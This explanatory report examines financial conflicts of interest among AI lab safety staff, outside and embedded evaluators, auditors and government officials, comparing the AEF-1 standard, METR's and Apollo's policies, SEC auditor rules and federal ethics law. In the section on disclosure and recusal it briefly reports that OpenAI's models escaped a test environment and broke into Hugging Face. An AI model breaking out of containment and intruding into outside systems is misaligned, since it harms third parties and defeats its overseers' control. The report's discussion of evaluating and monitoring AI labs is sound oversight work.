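# Financial conflicts of interest among AI lab staff, evaluators and safety auditors

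## Who judges AI safety and what financial stakes they can have

A person has a conflict of interest when a private interest could influence, or reasonably seem to influence, a judgement they owe to others. The conflict exists even if the judgement is not biased. Central bankers, financial auditors and doctors who advise on drugs have worked under rules about such conflicts for decades, but people in AI safety are only now writing their own. Those who judge whether advanced AI systems are safe may own shares in the companies that build them, hope to work there, or take a salary from an organisation whose donors own such shares.

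The companies concerned are the frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. Shares in some of them may soon become much easier to trade. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission for a public listing, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

### The four roles

Lab safety staff are employees of a frontier lab whose work informs or decides whether its models are safe to train, use or release. For example, some interpret "uplift" trials, which measure how much a model helps someone build a biological weapon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a public reply to a critic (reprinted by Mowshowitz) that the company had put very strong safeguards on its models after concerning results in these trials. He listed the safeguards among the steps that had cost the company commercially.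 Staff who interpret such trials often receive part of their pay in company stock.

An external evaluator is a person or organisation outside the lab that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. While preparing gpt-oss, a set of models that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI retrained the models to be as dangerous as it could make them, to estimate what a malicious user might achieve. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside reviewers criticised the method and how OpenAI changed the final procedure in response. An embedded evaluator works inside the lab, with access close to an employee's.

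A safety auditor verifies a lab's safety claims against a standard and issues a formal conclusion that others rely on. Nobody quite does this yet, but the consulting firm Accenture comes closest. Under a partnership that Anthropic announced in September 2026, Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic's announcement, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), says embedded evaluators can verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, which is the sort of thing an auditor would do. But it also states that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and an auditor needs a standard to certify against.

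The government officials who judge AI safety include legislators as well as testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, both of which OpenAI names as collaborators. In October 2026 Congress had a draft bill from Anthropic before it. Nathan Calvin, the critic Amodei was replying to, objected that the bill set an enormously high bar for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. Members of Congress decide how high that bar should be, and their decision would also affect the savings of any who own AI shares.

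### Outsiders inside the labs, autumn 2026

Until recently, the labs had final approval over what outside evaluators published. OpenAI's terms in late 2025 required assessors to sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their work for approval before publication. OpenAI offered them payment that never depended on the results, and some declined it. Anthropic had similar power over a review by three staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that the company could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers' conclusions did not change.

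In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access" too. Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that a METR team had started work with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the terms described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and desks. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic cannot veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information and decides whether a passage falls into one. Anthropic likens the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee.

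Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that there were redactions, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The terms also let METR publish a judgement that was awkward for Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

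OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors, each on its own terms:

- **Apollo Research**, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports. Apollo's statement, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, allows OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees in conversation unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can make that public.
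- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the most detailed account of terms that any of the four has given. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff and can screen them for conflicts of interest. Transluce controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, but cannot publish results on models that exist only inside OpenAI. An unredacted copy goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
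- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and sets its own priorities within the agreed access. The two also intend a further test of OpenAI's monitoring systems.
- **Goodfire**, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. To Mowshowitz this looks a lot like contract work.

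Labs also set conditions on when assessors can publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles OpenAI published in September for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published.

Critics thought the access fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila replied that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. The dispute was still unresolved on December 4, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's account that the pilot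 had been narrowed and might not support a definite finding.

An evaluator can also lose access granted on these terms. An organisation that wants access again has a reason to be agreeable, even if none of its staff own shares in the lab. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details.

### What counts as an interest

The clearest financial stake is shares in the lab under review. Employees often hold these as options or stock units that they do not yet fully own. *Vesting* is the schedule on which a grant becomes the employee's property, commonly over about four years, and employees who leave lose the unvested part. Staff of a private company turn stock into cash mainly through a *tender offer*, an invitation to sell shares at a set price, usually to the company or its investors. A *lock-up* is an agreement that stops insiders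 from selling for a period after a public listing, often around six months. An employee with a large unvested grant may therefore have most of her wealth tied to the company and be unable to sell any of her stock.

Conflict rules usually count a spouse's holdings because they affect the same household budget. Shares in a rival count too, because bad news for one lab can be good news for another. Shares in a supplier also count, because a chip maker, for example, sells less if a lab slows down. Holdings through a diversified fund are normally tiny by comparison. If someone has $500,000 in an index fund and one AI company makes up 2% of it, their exposure is $10,000, and a 3% fall in that company's shares costs them $300.

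Evaluators can also have a financial interest in a lab through past or prospective work for it. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), by the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman, describes several cases. METR's assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job. A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI on AI persuasion later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model. Another researcher left OpenAI for METR and is credited on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. Bak-Coleman does not show that any of these people biased a finding. He objects that the evaluators' own disclosure checklist covers only *simultaneous* employment, so it omits past fees and future jobs.

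An employer's financial ties can matter as much as an employee's. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire now assesses Anthropic's main rival. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements do not establish whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down. METR is funded by donations and refuses gifts made by frontier lab employees or at their direction, but several labs have given it access to their models and free use of them.

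### Biased judgement and inside information

A financial holding can bias a person's judgement, and access can let someone trade on inside information, meaning non-public information that a reasonable investor would consider important (lawyers call it material non-public information). Rules aimed at one of these harms often do little about the other.

A financial stake can bias someone who has no inside information. A legislator who owns AI shares and votes on a published bill after public hearings may know nothing that other investors do not, but the shares can still influence the vote. Insider trading is a separate problem, because it can involve people who had no prior stake. An evaluator who owns no stock could write a scrupulous report that will delay a release, then buy shares in a rival the evening before the report is published. The trade would exploit the report even though the report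 is sound. An office manager who makes no safety judgments but can see the calendar could make a similar trade.

Evaluators do hold information of this sort. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), the organisation tries to prevent leaks by restricting what it knows about unreleased models, including their capabilities, testing timetable and developer, to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. A trader would want a schedule of forthcoming models, and would probably also be interested in the evidence of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, which Anthropic struck from METR's November report.

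Some invented figures show how the bias works. An evaluator owns $2 million of a lab's shares and finds a fault serious enough to delay a release. Publication will cut the share price by 3%. The honest finding costs the evaluator

$2,000,000 × 0.03 = $60,000.

The same evaluator could instead hold a short position of $2 million, meaning that she has borrowed shares and sold them in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. The same finding would then earn her $60,000, and so would a false alarm if the market believed it. A rule that covers only ownership addresses shareholders' incentive to play down faults but misses short sellers' incentive to exaggerate them.

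A possible job at a lab can be as large a financial stake as stock in it. Suppose the lab might offer the evaluator a job worth $400,000 more than her current one, and an honest but harsh report would lower her chance of getting it by 15 percentage points. The report's expected cost to her is again $60,000.

The calculation changes if the fault might come out later anyway. If exposure after a cover-up would cut the share price by 10%, an evaluator with the same holding would lose $200,000. If she cannot sell in the meantime, she gains from silence only when the chance of exposure is below 30%, because at 30% her expected loss (0.30 × $200,000) equals the $60,000 she would lose by disclosing the fault now. An evaluator who can sell early avoids both losses. The two problems then combine, because her shares give her a motive to keep quiet and she can use her inside information to decide when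 to sell.

### The remedies

Five remedies recur in conflict-of-interest rules. They are listed here roughly from mildest to strictest, though a ban on trading any individual stock can be more restrictive than the forced sale of one small holding.

| Remedy | What it requires | Effect on biased judgement | Effect on insider trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Telling an employer, a regulator or the public about a private interest | Leaves the incentive in place, but lets others discount the judgement or object to it | Reports of trades leave a trail; the trade itself remains possible |
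| Recusal | Withdrawing from a particular decision or evaluation because of a conflict | Takes the conflicted person out of that decision | None, unless the person also loses access to the information |
| Blind trust | Handing assets to an independent trustee who manages them without telling the owner what is bought or sold | Little until the trustee has replaced the original assets, since the owner knows what went in | Takes trading decisions out of the owner's hands |
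| Trading ban | No buying, selling or both, in named securities or in all individual stocks | Leaves existing holdings, and may trap the owner in them | Aims squarely at it, for the securities covered |
| Divestiture | Selling or giving up an interest in order to end a conflict | Ends the incentive from that holding | Does not prevent a new purchase, a short sale or a trade in a rival |

Several tools adjust these. A blackout period is a temporary trading ban for people with access to sensitive information, typically around an announcement. A cooling-off period is a required gap between working for an organisation and judging it, or between judging it and working for it. It is the only tool here made for the job-offer problem. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among its protocols. A de minimis threshold is a value below which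 a rule treats an interest as too small to matter. The $300 in the index fund might fall below it. A waiver is official permission to take part despite a conflict.

Selling shares does not remove conflicts of interest that come from a funder or from an evaluator's hope of being invited back. This is one reason people who agree that conflicts matter still disagree about what to do.

### Four views

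One view is that disclosure and recusal are enough. Evaluators should declare their interests, recuse themselves from the worst cases and let readers judge. AEF-1, a standard from an association of AI evaluators, relies heavily on disclosure. A stricter view is that people who judge a lab should have no stake in it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adopts a version of this for outsiders, who "shouldn't hold equity" in the company they evaluate. Defenders of equity for lab safety staff reply that employees are in a different position, and that taking away their shares could make a lab lose the people it most needs. A third view is that personal shareholdings matter much less than who pays the evaluator and who chooses it. Anthropic partly accepts this, since it is paying Accenture but maintains that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported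 in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

Much of the disagreement depends on factual questions. The case for forcing experts to sell their stakes is weaker if stakes of ordinary size do not change their conclusions. If such stakes do change them, the case for relying on disclosure depends on whether disclosure deters or corrects the bias. Experience in other professions also provides evidence on whether blind trusts and forced sales remove a conflict, whether trading bans stop people from using what they know, and how many qualified people strict rules drive away.

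## The case for disclosure and recusal

People who favour disclosure and recusal point to a shortage of experts. METR lists about 25 technical staff on its website. The AI Evaluator Forum, the association that wrote the AEF-1 standard, has twelve member organisations. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first embedded assessment of any frontier lab, in March 2026, in which a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. That summer, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research nonprofit, had six days at OpenAI to investigate. They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

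New rules will add to these people's workload. Illinois now requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to use qualified independent evaluators.

Many of the people who could do this work learned it in or around the labs. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, presents the career of Page Hedley as a revolving door. Hedley advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, ran the AI programme at the grant-maker Longview Philanthropy, and now heads Guidelight, an evaluation group. A supporter of disclosure could cite the same career as a qualification, because someone who has worked inside a lab has a better idea of where its safety process might be weak. A rule that excluded everyone with past ties to the labs would exclude Hedley and a good part of the field.

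Recusal keeps more qualified evaluators available than a ban on holdings does. Suppose there are three labs and 25 qualified evaluators. Ten own no lab shares, and the other 15 each own shares in one lab, with five shareholders per lab. If nobody with lab shares may evaluate, ten people remain for every assessment. If shareholders step aside only when the lab they hold shares in is under review, 20 people can assess each lab. But if they must also step aside from reviews of that lab's competitors, only ten people are left again.

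Partial recusal is one way around this. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write treatment guidelines, count a panel member's tie to the maker of a competing drug or device as relevant. As Bak-Coleman notes, they still let that person join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. An evaluator who owned a rival's shares could likewise help design tests while colleagues wrote the conclusions. Those colleagues would need to check the tests, because a biased choice of test can determine the result.

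Disclosure also covers interests that a person cannot sell. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, told readers of his writing on AI that his wife, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, held equity in the company. He could not sell her shares, and full recusal would have meant no longer writing about what AI companies should do. Readers could learn from the disclosure that Anthropic's success would enrich his household, but not that he would later work there. He joined its technical staff in January 2025 and worked on its responsible scaling policy, which ties the company's safeguards to what its models can do.

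Disclosure is more useful to readers when several evaluators examine the same lab. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks labs to embed several organisations and let them explain where their conclusions differ. If an evaluator who owns OpenAI shares and one who owns none reach the same verdict on an OpenAI model, readers have less reason to worry about the shares. The argument assumes that readers discount a conflicted judgement by roughly the right amount, and psychologists have tested this assumption in experiments.

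### What AEF-1 forbids and what it asks evaluators to disclose

The Forum published AEF-1 in December 2025. The standard's lead author, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, and its early adopters include Transluce, METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio, so evaluators are largely writing their own rules. Much of the standard covers the conditions evaluators work under. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) describes its requirements as sufficient access to the model, computing power and time, and freedom to choose methods and present results.

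Clause 2.2 prohibits the developer of the system under test from having "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator. An evaluation group owned by the developer would fail this test. Weaker forms of dependence, such as METR's free use of the labs' models, are harder to classify. When Adan and colleagues score who controls the resources behind an evaluation, they give the evaluator only partial credit for computing or model access that a provider can withdraw. "Financial control" in Clause 2.2 could include this power to withdraw access, or it could mean something much narrower.

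Clause 2.4 requires only disclosure. Evaluators must disclose any conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including equity and shares that a spouse, partner or dependant holds directly. They must also disclose any stake that a competitor of the developer has in the evaluation organisation, and whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Evaluators answer questions on such points in a checklist near the end of the document and publish their answers with their reports.

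Under this wording, an evaluator who owns $2 million of a lab's shares can satisfy clause 2.4 by disclosing them, which leaves readers to decide whether to trust the evaluator's results.

In its letter of September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum asked that frontier AI companies not own or govern the organisations they embed, or have other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. It asked evaluators to "mitigate" conflicts as well as disclose them. But these minimum rules apply to organisations, and the letter sets no limit on the shares that individual staff may own.

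### METR's test and Apollo Research's rules

METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing in its reports any that remain. Bak-Coleman quotes the test in METR's full policy for deciding which conflicts matter. Staff write down the full details of each potential conflict and what the people involved contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable person outside METR who read all this would have "materially less trust in the assessment".

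This kind of test can catch interests that nobody thought to put on a checklist, such as a brother's shares or an old consulting job. It also accounts for what the conflicted person did. A shareholder who tidied the code for a chart poses less of a problem than one who drafted the conclusions. But METR's staff have to guess how an outsider would react to a colleague they know and probably trust. Bak-Coleman applies the same test to the whole field and doubts that the field passes. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar ties to them.

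Apollo Research has firmer rules for individuals. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four:

1. Apollo does not accept work if the pay depends on the outcome.
2. It does not take other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
3. It recuses anyone "considered to have a financial interest" in the organisation under evaluation from that evaluation.
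4. It does not accept work that would misrepresent its research.

Under the third rule, an Apollo researcher with shares in a lab must leave the evaluation. A METR researcher could in principle stay if METR thought a reasonable outsider would not mind. METR is stricter about its own income. It does not accept funding from labs, while Apollo generally charges them a market rate for its work.

| Situation | AEF-1 | METR | Apollo Research |
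|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator owns shares in the lab under review | Disclose | Mitigate if possible, otherwise disclose | Recuse |
| Evaluator's spouse owns them | Disclose | Apply the reasonable-person test | Recuse if Apollo counts this as a financial interest |
| Evaluator left the lab last year | General duty only; no specific question | Apply the reasonable-person test | No specific rule, unless a financial interest remains |
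| Evaluator is discussing a job at the lab | General duty only; no specific question | Apply the reasonable-person test | Recuse if Apollo counts this as a financial interest |

Apollo's rules set no minimum holding. Read literally, they would remove someone whose index fund contains a few dollars' worth of the lab's shares. METR's test would probably let that person stay, since its criterion is a material loss of trust, but METR's summary of its policy gives no figure either. Apollo's phrase "considered to have" means that somebody must decide what counts, but the rules do not specify who.

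The recusal rule no longer applies to an Apollo researcher who sold her stake last week, because she has no financial interest left. But if she sold because of something she had learned about the lab, the sale itself may have been insider trading. Neither Apollo's four published rules nor METR's summary covers trading, so beyond those rules, only the law prohibits an evaluator from buying shares in a lab's rival just before a damaging report on that lab. Apollo does limit sensitive information to as few people as practical, which reduces the number who could make such a trade. It also says the four rules are only some of the details of its internal policy, so it may have unpublished rules on trading.

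### An evaluator in job talks

The evaluator who was in job talks with Anthropic worked on METR's November 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR answered "No" to the AEF-1 checklist question about simultaneous employment, which was accurate because job talks are not employment. Bak-Coleman cites the case as a loophole in the standard, but his source is the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR disclosed the talks even though no specific question covered them.

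So disclosure worked to the extent that an outsider learned about the talks and publicly objected to them within a month. To decide how far to discount the assessment, a reader would also need to know when the talks began, whether the evaluator helped write the conclusions, and whether METR changed that person's duties. Bak-Coleman's short account of the case covers none of this. METR's reasonable-person test at least requires the right facts, since it starts from a full description of the conflict and of the person's contribution.

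Even a reader with all those facts would have struggled to correct for bias in this assessment. METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain what to make of it. When evidence is that ambiguous, a slight bias can change the conclusion. Because the evidence was redacted, outsiders could not interpret it themselves.

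The direction of the bias is also unclear, so a reader who knows about the job talks still does not know whether to adjust METR's estimate up or down. Someone who wants a job at Anthropic presumably wants to please the company, but a finding that AI greatly speeds up its research could worry regulators and excite investors just before a share listing.

Recusal would have avoided the problem. US law already requires federal officials to step aside from matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. METR could adopt the same rule for its staff, so that an evaluator who opened job talks with a lab would stop evaluating that lab until the talks ended. METR would lose a trained person partway through an assessment, which would be hard on an organisation of its size, but much less so than barring everyone who might someday want to work at Anthropic.

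### Bak-Coleman's objections

More broadly, Bak-Coleman complains that AEF-1 ignores what other fields have learned about conflicts of interest. The document is about 19 pages long, and nearly all of its 39 references are specific to AI. The policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is about one page long.

His first specific objection is that the employment question has no *look-back period*, the time during which past interests still count. The science journal *PNAS* counts competing interests from the 48 months before a paper's submission, and Bak-Coleman cites the medical journal *JAMA* as another example. A 48-month rule would have covered both the researcher who moved from OpenAI to METR in 2025 and the Transluce co-author who had consulted for OpenAI on GPT-4o, a model released in 2024.

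Look-back periods make more sense for jobs than for shares. A former employee may keep friends at the lab, and perhaps a belief in its approach, for years after leaving. Someone who has sold all her shares has no financial reason to protect their price, but someone who gave them to a relative might. Bak-Coleman gives a hypothetical example in which a brother and sister found an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation, which his father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with as much equity as he gave up. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question on the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of these conflicts. AEF-1 lists the holdings of a spouse, partner or dependant, but not those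 of a sister.

He also objects to how the standard treats competitors. Clause 2.2 only prohibits the developer under review from controlling the evaluator, so OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic. The evaluator would have to disclose any stake that OpenAI held, but could continue the evaluation. The real arrangement he has in mind is Anthropic's investment in Goodfire.

The only reply Bak-Coleman reports came after his first post, when some people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. His detailed criticisms of the standard followed on December 3, 2026. A defender of AEF-1 could answer that clause 2.4's general duty already covers recent jobs, job offers and a sister's shares, and could fairly add that METR disclosed the job talks without being asked. But a general duty works only when evaluators recognise their own conflicts, and specific questions exist for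 when they don't. Bak-Coleman found no mention of the METR researcher's recent job at OpenAI in the checklist for the report on OpenAI.

### Which gaps better wording could close

A few extra words would close most of these gaps. The employment question could cover the past 48 months as well as the present. A new question could ask whether anyone on the evaluation has sought, discussed or received a job offer from the developer or a competitor. The list of relatives could include parents and siblings, along with anyone the evaluator has given shares to. Clause 2.2 could also prohibit control by competitors. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum already opposes ownership or governance by "frontier AI companies" in general, which would rule out a competitor as well as the lab under review.

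Better questions would produce many more disclosures. People in the field often move between labs, charities and evaluators, so a typical report might list a dozen past ties, most of them harmless, and readers would struggle to pick out the one that mattered. The Forum could reduce this problem by borrowing from METR's test and asking evaluators to state what each conflicted person did on the assessment. It could also set a threshold for small shareholdings.

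Some incentives would escape disclosure however the questions were worded. An evaluator who hopes to join a lab can wait until her report is out before contacting it, and truthfully answer "No" to every question about job talks. A cooling-off period would deal with this. Charnock and colleagues suggest contractual cooling-off periods for embedded evaluators, but to protect the labs' intellectual property. The same contract term could also protect evaluators' judgement if it barred them from joining the lab they had reviewed as well as its competitors.

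Evaluators also want labs to invite them back, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot address this incentive. In its letter, the Forum asks labs not to retaliate over unflattering findings, and asks for funding that would continue after such findings. Labs and funders decide whether evaluators get these protections, whatever the evaluators disclose. Bak-Coleman also complains that donors to evaluation groups may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and fixing that also depends on the donors.

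AEF-1 could also specify what should happen after a disclosure. It could, for example, require evaluators with shares in the lab or a job offer from it to step aside, and allow those with an old consulting contract to continue once they had declared it. The rule would take only a paragraph to write, but evaluation groups would have to accept losing people at inconvenient times. METR has six employees inside Anthropic, so one recusal would remove a sixth of that team.

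## The case for holding no stake at all

If METR's staff could not own shares in Anthropic, METR would never have to pull someone off an assessment halfway through because of a shareholding, though it could still have to because of job talks. But the main argument for a flat ban concerns the people who have to rely on the finished report.

A safety certificate is useful only if insurers, customers and regulators believe it. US financial auditors have long worked under this principle. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that accurate financial statements were not enough, because "the public must also perceive them as being accurate". The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has quoted that passage when revising its rules for auditors. When it overhauled those rules in 2000, it cited testimony from John Whitehead, a retired chairman of Goldman Sachs, that capital markets would suffer if investors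 could not rely absolutely on financial statements.

Readers of AI safety reports have even more reason to care about motives, because they often cannot see the evidence. If one of METR's evaluators had owned Anthropic shares, a suspicious reader of the redacted November assessment could not have checked its conclusions against the evidence.

Supporters of a ban also argue that bias can be unconscious. Suppose an uplift trial finds that novices with access to a model do slightly better at a dangerous task than novices without it. The evaluator has to decide whether the difference is noise, whether to run more trials and how strongly to word the summary. She could defend any of these choices, and she may sincerely believe that her $2 million of stock did not influence her. Disclosure and recusal work only if somebody notices a conflict and thinks it worth acting on, which a ban does not require.

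A ban is also easier to check. An evaluator either owns shares in a lab or doesn't, and her employer can find out from brokerage statements or, for a private company, from the lab's own list of shareholders. Without a ban, colleagues who need her on the project have to judge whether a holding would make a reasonable outsider trust the report "materially less", as METR's policy puts it, which is a matter of opinion.

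### The rule for US financial auditors

Rule 2-01 of the SEC's accounting regulations (SEC, 2021) starts with a general standard much like METR's. An auditor is not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially. The rule then lists relationships that automatically end an auditor's independence, so nobody has to guess how a reasonable investor would see them.

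An auditor may not hold any direct investment in a client, including stocks, bonds, notes and options. Even a single share breaks the rule. Money in a fund or trust also counts as a direct investment if the auditor has a say in what the fund buys, or if the fund is not diversified and has 20% or more of its money in the client.

**Indirect interests.** Other holdings through funds matter only if they are material. An auditor can invest in a diversified fund that owns the client's shares, as long as she, her family and any colleagues acting with her own no more than 5% of the fund. Ordinary savers do not come near this limit, which would be $500 million in a $10 billion fund.

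The ban applies to the accounting firm and to its "covered persons". These include everyone on the audit team, anyone who advises the team on technical questions, and everyone who supervises the audit, up to the firm's chief executive. They also include partners in the lead auditor's office, even if they never work on the audit, and partners or managers who do at least ten hours of other work for the client.

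A covered person's spouse and dependants face the same ban on investments. Parents, siblings and adult children do not, but the audit firm loses its independence if one of them controls the client, owns more than 5% of it in a publicly reported stake, or has a senior accounting job there. In Bak-Coleman's hypothetical, a sister runs the company her brother is evaluating, so she would meet both the control test and the job test.

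Covered persons cannot directly invest in a company that has significant influence over the client if that company's stake in the client is material to the company. The client also cannot directly invest in the audit firm. Under a similar rule, Anthropic's investment in Goodfire would stop Goodfire from auditing Anthropic. The investment would not stop Goodfire from auditing OpenAI, because Rule 2-01 does not ban ties to a client's competitors.

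An audit firm can lose its independence if a member of its audit team takes a job overseeing the client's financial reporting too soon. The required gap is one year, counted back from the start of the audit for the year in which the person takes the job. Suppose a company files its 2025 accounts on March 1, 2026. The SEC treats the 2026 audit as starting the next day, so anyone who joins the company as finance chief later in 2026 must have been off the audit team for the whole year before March 2, 2026. If an auditor worked on the team in June 2025 and took the job in September 2026, her old firm would therefore lose its independence, even though 15 months had passed. The rule puts pressure on the firm, which has the most to lose, to keep its staff from moving too early.

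The SEC allows time to dispose of some holdings. Someone who inherits shares in a client has up to 30 days to dispose of them once she knows about them and is able to sell. A firm can take on a new client in which its staff have holdings, as long as it becomes independent before it signs the contract or starts work. Partners who are covered only because they share an office with the audit team get a similar grace period for shares that a spouse earns at work, but members of the team do not.

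Under these rules, an AI safety auditor could not be married to a lab employee who holds stock in the company she audits. Many people in AI safety have friends and partners at the labs, so this provision might exclude more of them than the ban on owning shares themselves.

### The rule for US officials

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Assets and Conflict of Interest Regulation in the Executive Branch*, federal law does not generally require officials to sell conflicting assets, though an agency can demand it. The main statute instead requires officials to recuse themselves from decisions that affect what they own, with criminal penalties for violations. It therefore only partly supports the case for a flat ban.

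The United States Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), usually known as 18 U.S.C. 208, applies to executive branch staff, including temporary and unpaid advisers. They may not take a substantial part in a "particular matter" if they know they have a financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner or outside employer count as the official's own, as do those of any organisation with which the official is negotiating for a job. The statute does not restrict how members of Congress vote on AI bills, because they are not executive branch staff.

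A particular matter is one that focuses on specific people or an identifiable group. The Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) gives the example of a regulation that applies only to meat-packing companies. A safety rule for all employers is too broad to count. By the same reasoning, a testing requirement for frontier AI labs would be a particular matter, while general advice on economic growth would not, even if it mentioned AI.

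The effect on the official's interest must also be direct and predictable. It does not have to be large, but the ethics office exempts small holdings in publicly traded companies. In the 2009 edition of its regulation, an official and her immediate family could together own:

- up to $15,000 in the companies that are parties to a specific matter, such as an investigation or a contract;
- up to $25,000 in all affected companies, if the companies they own are affected by a specific matter without being parties to it;
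- up to $25,000 in any one company, and $50,000 in all affected companies, when she works on a general rule for an industry.

The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the first limit from $5,000 to $15,000. Rising share prices can push an official over a limit even if she buys nothing. In one of the office's examples, an official's stock in a contractor rises in value to $17,500, and he must then step aside, seek a waiver or sell the excess.

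Diversified funds are exempt at any value. Sector funds, which concentrate on one industry, are exempt only if a household's funds in that sector total $50,000 or less. An official with $35,000 in one health fund is over the limit if their spouse has $40,000 in another. A fund counts as diversified if it has no stated policy of concentrating on an industry, so a broad fund with half its money in AI companies could still qualify.

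The exemptions for small shareholdings cover only publicly traded securities, according to the Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024). An official with $500 of stock in a private lab would therefore have to step aside from a review of that lab, but if the lab went public, she could own up to $15,000 of its stock and still take part. Under the same guidance, the exemptions do not apply to any asset that the official's own agency has banned. An agency that tests AI models could therefore set its limit at zero by banning stock in AI labs.

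An official can also ask for a waiver. The person who appointed her must decide in writing that her interest is "not so substantial" that it is likely to affect the integrity of her work. Members of federal advisory committees can qualify for one under a looser test, which requires only that the need for their services outweigh the potential conflict. The public can request copies of both kinds of waiver.

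### David Sacks's waivers

The best-known use of these waivers in AI policy involves David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He served unpaid as a *special government employee*, a temporary adviser who may work up to 130 days in a year. According to a New York Times investigation, *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025), he received two waivers in March 2025, including a 39-page waiver for AI. According to the waivers, he had sold or was selling most of his crypto and AI assets, and the rest were too small to influence him.

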